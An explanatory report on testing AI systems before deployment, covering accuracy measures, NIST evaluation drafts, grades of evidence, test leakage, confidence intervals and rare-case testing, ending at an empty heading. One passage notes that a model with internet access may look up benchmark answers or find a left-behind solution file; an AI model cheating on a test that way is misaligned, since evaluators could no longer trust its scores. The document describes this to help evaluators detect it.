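# Testing AI systems before deployment and verifying that the testing holds

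## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and when does testing count as verified?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a structured assessment of an AI system before an organisation puts it to real use. Part of the evaluation is testing, in which someone runs the system on chosen cases and scores the results. It can also include interviews, surveys and document reviews. Most organisations buy their AI systems, so the vendor and the buyer share the work. The vendor, which may not have built the underlying model, supplies the system and usually provides test results. The buyer, which will use the system, has to decide whether those results are good enough.

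Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its system for spotting urgent chest scans is "94% accurate". The hospital still does not know how many scans the vendor used, where they came from, or who decided which were urgent. It does not know whether the errors are mostly missed emergencies or false alarms, which take a radiologist a few minutes to check. Nor does it know whether the errors cluster among older patients or in scans from one make of machine, whether the vendor tested the current version, or whether anyone outside the vendor has looked at the test. Gaps like these are common. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) observe that even the basic questions about consequential systems often go unanswered, starting with "Does it work as intended? For whom?"

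### The four counts behind an accuracy figure

Imagine that the vendor's figure comes from 1,000 scans, of which 50 were truly urgent, and that the results fell out like this:

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raised an alert | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| System raised no alert | 20 | 910 | 930 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system was right on 30 + 910 = 940 scans, so the 94% figure is correct. But a system that never raised an alert would have been right on 950, or 95%.

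Four other measures add detail that accuracy leaves out. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. With only 50 urgent scans, chance alone could have moved that figure by ten points or more. Specificity is the share of the other cases that the system correctly does not flag, here 910 of 950, or about 96%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the system's alerts that are correct, here 30 of 70, or 43%. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition, here 5%. A system that is 94% accurate can therefore miss 40% of emergencies, and most of its alerts can be wrong.

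PPV depends heavily on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If sensitivity and specificity stay as they are in the table, the PPV drops to about 13% in a clinic where only 1% of scans are urgent and rises to 78% in an emergency department where 20% are. Accuracy is higher in the clinic, at 95%, than in the emergency department, at 89%. A vendor can therefore report higher accuracy by testing where urgent scans are rarer, without improving the system.

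Vendors also quote AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Many systems give each case a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random true case scores above a random other case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold or change with the base rate alone, so it is useful for comparing systems but a poor guide to using one. It cannot be calculated from the four counts above. Fifty urgent scans and 950 others make 47,500 pairs of one urgent scan and one other. In 27,300 pairs, the system flagged only the urgent scan, so that scan must have scored higher. In 800 pairs, it flagged only the other scan, so the urgent one must have scored lower. The counts do not determine which scan scored higher in the remaining 19,400 pairs, so the AUROC could lie anywhere from 0.57 to 0.98. A buyer who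 has an excellent AUROC but no threshold also cannot work out how many emergencies the system will miss.

Systems that write text or carry out tasks seldom yield four clean counts. The evaluator first needs an expected answer or a list of criteria to score against, and then a grader, so a chatbot's percentage score depends partly on the grader. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's guide *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) rates human graders as the most reliable but hard to scale. Fixed rules work for objective criteria. A second language model can grade open-ended answers in bulk, but its verdicts may vary from run to run and it may share the biases of the system under test.

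A pre-deployment evaluation covers accuracy, edge-case safety, bias and robustness. The last three concern where and when errors occur. If several of the 20 missed scans show a rare condition that kills within the hour, the system has a problem with edge-case safety, which is its behaviour on rare or extreme inputs where an error may do serious harm. If most of the missed scans come from women, the problem is bias. If the misses double when the hospital replaces its scanners, the system lacks robustness, which is how well performance holds when inputs, users, settings or versions change. A system with 94% accuracy could have any of these problems, and ordinary test cases may not expose them. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of NIST guidance by a US privacy group, therefore lists stress tests beyond a system's known limitations and tests under conditions like those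 of past incidents.

### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

People in the field use these four words loosely and sometimes interchangeably. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tried to distinguish them in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline released on July 29, 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump. A "zero draft" is a text that NIST prepares and then gives to the private-sector committees that write standards. NIST still listed this one as an outline a year later, at the end of July 2026, so its definitions are only proposals, though NIST took two of them from ISO 9000, a long-established family of quality standards.

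Evaluation is the broadest term. It means using a documented method to determine, with numbers or qualitative judgement, whether and how far something meets documented criteria. One of NIST's examples is an organisation that compares several software vendors to find the best one for its needs. Testing is one of many methods of evaluation, and it uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure particular characteristics. For example, a test might measure how many inputs from a fixed dataset a system answers correctly, or how the system handles many queries at once.

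Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and either may use tests. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. In NIST's example, a software provider wants to confirm that the system it has developed matches the client's specifications. Validation checks that a system meets the needs of its intended use, as when an organisation confirms that a system it is buying serves its business needs. The scan reader in the table would pass verification if its specification calls for 60% sensitivity, but it would still fail validation if the hospital plans to let unflagged scans wait until Monday.

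According to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements, and verification does not. A vendor can complete verification in its own offices but often cannot complete validation, because it does not know who will read the alerts or what happens when one fails to appear. A brochure's claim that a product is "clinically validated" may be true of some hospital's use even if no one has examined the buyer's.

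NIST also acknowledges that nobody can, in general, formally verify today's large models (prove mathematically that they behave as specified), and that many findings will be tendencies and likelihoods. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of evaluation research, uses the label "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV) for the stricter tradition that seeks guaranteed bounds on performance. The survey found this approach among the least represented at recent AI venues, and explains that it requires a deep understanding of the system, which is often lacking for general-purpose AI.

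### Who can see what

Getting a model from training to use in a hospital usually involves three organisations, though one company may fill the first two roles.

The model developer knows the model and how it was built. It may also know what the training data contained, which matters because a model trained on the test questions will score too high on them. NIST points out that the developer is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will apply the model. Developers also have a stake in the results they publish. Abdu and Jacobs, in an essay for the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, note that the companies that create AI also play a key role in designing and marketing its evaluations.

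The vendor builds a product around the model by adding instructions, filters, searchable documents and perhaps tools that let the model act. These additions change what can go wrong. Singapore AISI gives the example of a model that makes things up. On its own, it may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, it may invent a refund policy, and with permission to act, it may process the wrong refund. A developer's score for the model therefore cannot replace a test of the product. The vendor can see its own additions and test data, but if it rents the model from someone else, it may know little more about the training data than the buyer does.

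The buyer knows how the system will be used. A hospital, for example, has the patients, the scanners, the staff and, eventually, the outcomes. But a buyer normally cannot inspect the model, and it sees only what the vendor chooses to show of the vendor's own test. Sometimes the buyer is not allowed to run its own test. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school whose licence for a generative AI platform would have prohibited any "test or review" of the platform. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests that it may have been boilerplate and that other buyers may have signed it.

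So no one in this chain has everything a full evaluation needs. The party best placed to run tests knows the least about how the system will be used, which is the main reason a buyer has to ask what kind of evidence supports a claim.

### Five grades of evidence

The evidence for a claim such as "94% accurate" falls into one of five grades.

| Grade | What the buyer has | What may still be wrong |
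|---|---|---|
| Asserted | A figure in a brochure or a sales meeting | Anything, including whether a test took place |
| Documented | A written account of the cases, method, system version and results | The account may contain errors or omit unfavourable runs |
| Reproduced | The same result from someone other than the tester, who repeated the test | The cases may be too easy, or unlike those in real use |
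| Independently tested | Results from a body outside both vendor and buyer, on cases that the vendor did not choose | The cases may still be unlike the buyer's |
| Validated on the buyer's own cases | Results from the buyer's own patients, equipment and staff | The sample may be small, and the results will age |

Testing is verified when someone other than the tester has checked that the testing was done as described and that the results support the claim. NIST uses "verification" differently, to mean checking the system itself. A vendor can therefore verify its system well against the specification and still give the buyer unverified testing, if no one else has checked the vendor's work.

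Documentation makes a check possible but does not meet the definition on its own. NIST wants such reports to explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, how far the results generalise, and why they made the choices they did. Vendors' reports may well fall short of that. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on benchmark testing, NIST conceded that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

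Reproducing a result confirms what the test found, but a sound test can still mislead if it doesn't measure what the claim is about. NIST describes an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model, leaving out the infrastructure around it. Someone could repeat that work perfectly and get the same answer without learning whether the whole system is secure. Similarly, reproducing the 94% result verifies it for these 1,000 scans, but you would need further evidence to claim 94% in your hospital.

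An independent test checks a vendor's claim directly, without relying on the vendor's own test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST began offering a version of this in 2026, called the AI Technology Evaluation. Organisations submit a meaningful task and a dataset that nobody else can access, which prevents model makers from training on it, and NIST measures leading models on that data. A hospital that contributed its scans would learn how those models perform on its own cases. This evidence would be close to the top grade, but it would cover only the models and not the product a vendor proposes to sell the hospital.

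The grades measure how independent the evidence is of the vendor's word, and a high grade does not make up for poor work. A careless trial on forty local scans may well be weaker evidence than a thorough vendor study on four thousand.

### From the intended use to the decision

An evaluation starts with a statement of the system's intended use and ends with a decision to deploy it, deploy it for a narrower use, test further or decline. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a current example of a structured method for the steps in between. NIST opened the draft for comment from August 7 to October 6, 2026. Organisations that follow the framework build their own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", out of Events and Tools. The Events and Tools produce data on what NIST calls Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026),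 in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the framework's four stages: articulate and organise; define and construct; apply and measure; and synthesise and interrogate.

In the first stage, the hospital would write down which patients' scans the system will read, who acts on an alert, and what harm a missed alert could cause. In the second, it would choose the measures and gather the test cases. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to pick cases that represent the system's actual purpose, to cover the known ways of failing, and to access the system as its users will, with the same filters and tools in place. The third stage is to run the tests, which can be of several kinds. In a pilot that NIST (2025) described, evaluators combined tests of the model, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and trials with people in the field.

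The fourth stage is interpretation, which Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, thinks may matter most. He would want to know what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose their measures, what limited the results and what they left untested. He would ask the same questions about a vendor's report. The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks sees this as a strength, but it means two vendors could each complete a TEVV-Athlon and have measured entirely different things. Buyers therefore cannot evaluate the claim that a product "has been through TEVV" without seeing the objectives and the data.

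None of this determines how well a system must perform. Singapore AISI suggests two ways of setting a threshold where no universal standard exists. One is to name failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and to fix and retest the system until they no longer occur. The other is to compare the system with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same work. It seems wise to choose the unacceptable failures and the comparison before the results arrive, since a buyer who has already seen a score of 94% will easily convince itself that 94% is enough. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound because a system's surroundings change, and some systems change too. The hospital's approval should therefore name the version and the use it covers, and the date by which someone will test again.

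## How is accuracy measured so that the figure can be relied on?

To measure accuracy, evaluators define a correct answer, sample the test cases, label them, keep them separate from the training data, set the decision threshold, run the system, score its outputs and report how uncertain the result is. A mistake at any of these steps can change the accuracy figure by several percentage points, and readers cannot detect it from the figure alone.

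Two documents from 2026 guide evaluators of language models through these steps. NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30 and took comments until March 31. It is mainly for technical staff, including those at organisations that deploy AI. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators. The network, made up of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed the document in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

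NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 as of early December 2026. The network was still citing the initial draft in July. NIST announced its newest evaluation draft on November 24 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but that draft is on another subject.

### Defining, sampling and labelling

For the hospital's scan reader, "urgent" could mean that a radiologist would want to act within the hour, or that the patient turned out to need treatment that day. Some scans will be urgent under one definition but not the other, so the evaluator has to choose one before collecting any data. The network asks for a precise definition of what the test measures, a note of what it excludes, and separate measurements for each part of a skill that has several. The measure should also suit the purpose. In the network's example, a firm that screens job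 applicants might care most about not missing strong candidates, and so need high sensitivity, or about not letting weak ones through, and so need high PPV.

Many evaluators use a benchmark, a ready-made set of questions with a scoring method, instead of writing their own test. The NIST draft urges them to document whether the benchmark measures the thing of interest directly or is only a proxy for it, as Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports. (A benchmark can also fail to measure what its name promises, a problem for a later section.)

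The most defensible sample is a random draw from a list of real cases, such as every chest scan the hospital took last year. A vendor who picks clear, textbook scans will get a better score from the same system. Difficulty also matters when comparing products, because an easy test can't tell them apart once they all score near the top. The network calls such a test "saturated".

Then someone has to label the cases, usually experts who have not seen the system's output. Their mistakes count against the system. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system will score 97%, and up to half of the apparent errors of a system that scores 94% may be errors in the labels. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors that its researchers found in τ-bench, a well-known customer-service benchmark, while measuring how well AI agents could predict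 which tasks they would get right. When the researchers removed the tasks with faulty answers, almost all the agents scored better on this measure. Some had looked overconfident because they were sure of correct answers that had been marked wrong.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

A test shows what a system can do with new cases only if the cases are new to it. Leakage, also known as contamination, occurs when test material gets into the training data. Public benchmarks are especially exposed, since their questions and answers are on websites that developers collect for training text. Leakage is less obvious with medical images. If one scan of a patient goes into the training set and another into the test set, the model may do well partly because it was trained on that patient's other scan. Putting all of a patient's scans in the same set avoids this.

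Suppose a language model answers 188 of 200 test questions correctly, or 94%. If 100 of those questions had leaked into its training data and it had memorised the answers, then it got 88 of the other 100 right, and its accuracy on new questions is nearer 88%. The results don't show which answers were memorised, and a buyer cannot search the training data to find out, but they can write fresh questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. A fall could also mean that the fresh questions are harder.

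Leakage can happen without an exact copy, and the network warns that training on a benchmark's format alone may raise the score. It can also happen during the test, if a model with internet access looks up the benchmark's answers or finds a solution file that someone left in the test environment. According to Smith, this is why the NIST draft treats the decision to allow internet access as particularly consequential. The network suggests disabling access where the task does not need it and scanning the transcripts for signs of cheating.

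The network's other remedy is to keep the questions or answers private. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, does this with datasets that organisations contribute. Developers can also submit their models, according to NIST (2026), and NIST runs them all on the hidden data with the same metrics. It publishes the scores under each model's name, with measures of uncertainty.

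The programme started small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, and in each the model receives text and an image and replies in text.

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curating variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in imagery | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

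The launch included results from only one model, called "Example Model 1" in the overview. In the first of four planned phases, NIST will accept very few additional tests and models, so a hospital that wants its scans included may wait a long time. NIST also cautions in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect scores on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement of a product.

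Outsiders cannot check the labels on hidden data, so errors like τ-bench's could survive for longer. A developer who submits successive versions can also learn from the scores alone which changes help on the hidden test, which is a slow form of leakage. AITE looks like a good answer to memorised questions, but for now most buyers can learn very little from it about the product they are considering.

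### Fixing the settings and running the test

Leakage can also occur when evaluators use the test cases to choose a system's settings, such as a scan reader's alert threshold or a language model's prompt. If they try several versions and report the best score, some of its lead over the others will be luck. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 92%. If their errors were independent, the best of the twenty would typically score about 95% on 200 questions. Real prompts tend to fail on many of the same questions, which makes the bias smaller, but it is always upward.

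The remedy is to choose on one set of cases and report on another. The network describes failure to do this as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests a three-way split, with no case in more than one set:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for looking at the model's behaviour by hand;
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
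- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the network says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. A pool of 1,000 cases might therefore leave 200 for the final test. The network also regards preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down their planned experiments and have them approved before they get access to the model.

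Practical details of the run can also distort the score. Two companies may host versions of the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. The network recommends doing a small trial run first and investigating if the scores don't roughly match published ones. Evaluators should record the model version, the host and all the settings, and keep full logs of inputs and outputs. They should also read some of the failed responses, because the total score doesn't distinguish a model that lacked the knowledge from one that misread the instructions, refused to answer or put the right answer in the wrong format.

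All of these practices take money and staff, and the network acknowledges that it is still an open question which ones an evaluator with limited resources should put first. A buyer with two weeks and one analyst will therefore have to choose without guidance from the network.

### Scoring free text

A person or a second language model has to grade free-text answers. Evaluators usually give the grader a rubric, which lists a few scoring levels and what an answer must contain to reach each one.

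Even with a rubric, graders disagree. Simple percentage agreement makes this look less serious than it is, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person and a model judge both grade a chatbot's 200 answers:

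| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| Person: wrong | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The person and the judge both give the chatbot 94%, and they agree on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%. But two graders who each passed 94% of answers at random would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 89%. Kappa is therefore only (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Of the twelve answers that the person marked wrong, the judge marked only four wrong. A vendor could truthfully report that its automated scoring "matches human accuracy to the percentage point" even though the scoring is nearly useless for finding the chatbot's mistakes.

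The network therefore wants evaluators to check a judge against human grades on a representative sample, and suggests they consider using several judges or rubrics. It makes sense to first measure how well two human graders agree, because a judge is unlikely to agree with people more than they agree with each other. Evaluators comparing products should use the same judge and rubric for all of them.

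An imperfect judge can still be useful if the evaluator measures its bias. The network mentions a technique called prediction-powered inference. Say a judge grades 5,000 answers and passes 96%. People then grade a random 200 of those answers and pass 93%, while the judge passed 96% of the same 200. The evaluator subtracts the three-point gap from the judge's pass rate on the full set and reports 93%, with an interval that allows for chance in both the large sample and the gap. When the judge mostly agrees with people, that interval is narrower than the one the 200 human grades would give on their own.

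More broadly, the network worries that automated scoring can pull evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. An automated judge can check whether a discharge letter mentions every drug on a list, but it is harder to score whether the patient will understand the letter, so that question is more likely to drop out of the test.

### How uncertain is 94%?

Suppose the evaluator has done all this well, and the system was right on 188 of 200 randomly drawn cases. Another 200 cases would probably have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

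A good choice for proportions is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.94 and n = 200, this gives 0.932 ± 0.034, or about 90% to 96.5%. The interval extends further below 94% than above it because the true accuracy has more room to be lower than higher. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 100%. If a system gets all 200 cases right, the textbook formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible, while the Wilson formula gives 98.1% to 100%.

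A score of 188 out of 200 therefore cannot support a claim of "at least 92%". To support it, the vendor would need the same accuracy on about 800 cases, which gives an interval of 92.1% to 95.4%. Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the width of the interval. The network recommends that evaluators do a power analysis before the test begins, to calculate how many cases they need to detect a difference of a given size. Both the network and the NIST draft recommend reporting results with a standard error or an interval. According to Smith, the draft also asks evaluators to qualify their claims and not to treat a score as evidence about anything the benchmark doesn't cover.

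The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and often they aren't. The 200 scans might come from 40 patients with five scans each. If a patient has an unusual chest, the system may get all five wrong, so the fifth scan adds little to what the first four have shown. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same cluster, from 0 for none to 1 when the results in a cluster are always all correct or all wrong. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 200 scans then carry about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 86% to 98%. With ρ = 1 there are effectively only 40 cases, and the interval runs from 82% to 98%. The accuracy is 94% throughout, but a buyer who knows the number of scans and not the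 number of patients cannot tell which interval applies. Tests of language models have clusters too, for example when ten questions concern the same document.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by leaked questions, wrong labels or a hand-picked sample. In the earlier example of leaked questions, accuracy on new questions was about 88%, below the entire original interval.

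### The benchmark and the questions it stands for

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set. Estimates of the two are often close, but the uncertainty of those estimates differs.

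The reason is that a score varies from two sources, which the AI 800-2 draft also names, according to Princeton University. A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and a different draw of questions might have been easier or harder. Call the variance within questions W and the variance between questions B. If the evaluator asks n independent questions k times each, the standard errors are:

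benchmark accuracy: √(W ÷ nk)

generalised accuracy: √((B + W/k) ÷ n)

For a system with 94% accuracy, B and W add up to 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.0564. If two-thirds of this is B, the margin of error (1.96 standard errors) on 200 questions asked once each is about 1.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.3 points for generalised accuracy. Asking each question five times cuts the first margin to 0.9 points but the second only to 2.8, because repetition adds no new questions. A scan reader that always gives the same answer to the same scan has no W. Its measured accuracy of 94% is therefore exact for those 200 scans, and the Wilson interval reflects only uncertainty about its accuracy on other scans.

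To estimate generalised accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which are well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple model of this type gives each AI system an ability, a, and each question a difficulty, d, and assumes that

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the system's chance of answering that question correctly. A system with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 73% chance on one of difficulty 2. The evaluator fits the model to every system's answers at once and assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Generalised accuracy is then the system's average chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark happens to have. Each system's answers help to pin down how hard the questions are, which makes the estimates for the others more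 precise. The price is a set of extra assumptions, though the method offers some ways of checking them.

The team tried this on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual method of averaging all the scores and dividing their standard deviation by √n gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The same method was valid for generalised accuracy, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals around similar estimates. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. One model is then better on those particular questions, but the test has not shown that it would be better on a new set.

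The mixed models also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, their results were fairly consistent on each question and varied more between questions. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, their results were less consistent on each question. An organisation might be able to avoid using a model for the kinds of table question it keeps getting wrong, but errors that come and go on the same question would be harder to avoid.

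Generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy on a wider set of similar questions, depends on what counts as "similar". Few benchmark writers draw their questions at random from a defined list, so the wider set is usually hypothetical. It also consists of benchmark questions, which may not resemble the questions a hospital's staff would ask. If a hospital draws its test cases at random from its own records, the interval around its measured accuracy describes the accuracy it could expect on the rest of those records.

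## How are rare and dangerous cases tested before release?

Suppose one chest scan in 2,000 shows a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that presses on the heart and can kill quickly. A hospital that tests its scan reader on 1,000 randomly drawn scans has a 61% chance of drawing none of these. If it draws one and the system misses it, measured accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. A random sample is the best basis for an overall accuracy figure, but it provides very little evidence about the cases where an error would be worst. To get that evidence, evaluators can test far more cases or deliberately seek out dangerous ones.

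### What a clean run of cases proves

A system that gets through n cases without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

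p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system passes n test cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A vendor with 1,000 clean cases can therefore claim only a failure rate below 0.3%. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000, like the hallucination rate at issue in a Texas case covered in a later section, takes about 300,000 cases if none fail and about 474,000 if one does.

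The test cases also have to include enough examples of the dangerous condition. To show that the scan reader misses fewer than 1% of tension pneumothoraces, the hospital needs 300 scans that show one, all correctly flagged. With one in 2,000 scans showing the condition, the hospital would have to draw about 600,000 at random to get those 300. Somebody also has to establish the right answer for every case, and at a minute per scan, 300,000 scans would take a radiologist 5,000 hours. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. An update can introduce new failures, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each version.

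### The self-driving car calculation

The classic statement of the problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed to reach various conclusions with 95% confidence.

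| Conclusion | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

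The 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than people, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before release, at least for deaths and injuries. They suggested adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

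One objection is that the calculation ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already have from their engineering work. For example, a car might have a fault that causes a failure in one trip in 10,000. If developers are 90% sure that the fault is absent, 10,000 trips without a failure make them about 96% sure. If they start at 50%, the same trips raise their confidence only to 73%. The post acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

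Developers have since come to rely on this broader kind of argument. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, assesses readiness with a safety case, a structured argument from several kinds of evidence. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum mileage for assessing death rates. But Waymo could collect this data only after putting driverless cars on the road, and it calls the data "retrospective validation".

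Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and a 68% lower overall crash rate than for human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, July 2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population.

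These comparisons involve some judgement. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, explains that researchers read each account of a Waymo crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, so that they could compare Waymo's crashes with those human drivers report. Waymo's advantage also ranged from a 76% lower crash rate in Phoenix to a 35% lower rate in San Francisco, and in Austin its rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. IIHS complains that patchy US data make crash rates hard to compare, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

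Driving 271 million miles is still not enough to measure even a large improvement in the death rate with much precision. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used in 2016, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance.

### Starting from the harm

Most buyers will never have millions of test cases, so they have to choose the cases that matter. One way to do this is hazard analysis, in which the evaluator names a harm and works backwards to its possible causes.

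In the hospital, the harm might be that a patient with a tension pneumothorax dies while the scan waits in a queue. The system might miss the collapsed lung, flag it but send the alert to a doctor who has gone home, or never receive the scan because of a network fault. An accuracy test would catch only the first of these. For each failure, the evaluator then asks what would stop the error from reaching the patient. Singapore AISI recommends asking which risks the existing safeguards leave uncovered, what happens if a safeguard fails, and how serious each failure would be. For systems that act through other software, it also recommends considering tools that return garbled results or stop working.

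Hazard analysis produces a list of things to test, and sometimes a simple fix, such as sending an alert to a second doctor if nobody answers it within ten minutes. It does not show how often anything goes wrong. It is also limited by what the participants can imagine, so it helps to include a radiologist and a night-shift nurse as well as an engineer.

The next step is to turn the list into scenarios and track which ones the test covers. Singapore AISI suggests mapping all the categories and variations before selecting cases from each. If the hospital cares about 12 conditions, 5 age groups, 4 makes of scanner and 3 patient positions, there are 720 combinations. If it cannot find a scan for each, it can settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values (such as a child and a portable scanner) appears in at least one scan. This would take only 60 well-chosen scans.

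A vendor that reports "100% scenario coverage" may have written the list of scenarios itself. Full coverage means only that every scenario on the list was tested. It is also little evidence of reliability within each scenario, since one correct answer in a scenario rules out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 95%.

### Collecting the rare cases on purpose

An enriched test set contains far more of the rare cases than ordinary use would. The hospital might search ten years of records, or ask other hospitals, for 300 scans with a tension pneumothorax. If the system misses 15 of them, its miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. A random sample large enough to give such a precise estimate would be unaffordable.

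The result applies only to those cases. Because the set's base rate is artificial, the system's overall accuracy and positive predictive value on it do not carry over to the hospital. The evaluator has to combine the miss rate from the enriched set with the real frequency of the condition. If the hospital does 100,000 scans a year and one in 2,000 shows a tension pneumothorax, it would see 50 cases a year, and the system would miss two or three.

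Enriched sets can also be easier than reality, because the hospital can find only the cases that somebody diagnosed. If doctors overlooked the faintest collapsed lungs, those scans are still in the archive with a normal label, so they won't be among the set's collapsed-lung cases.

### Simulating what is too rare or too dangerous

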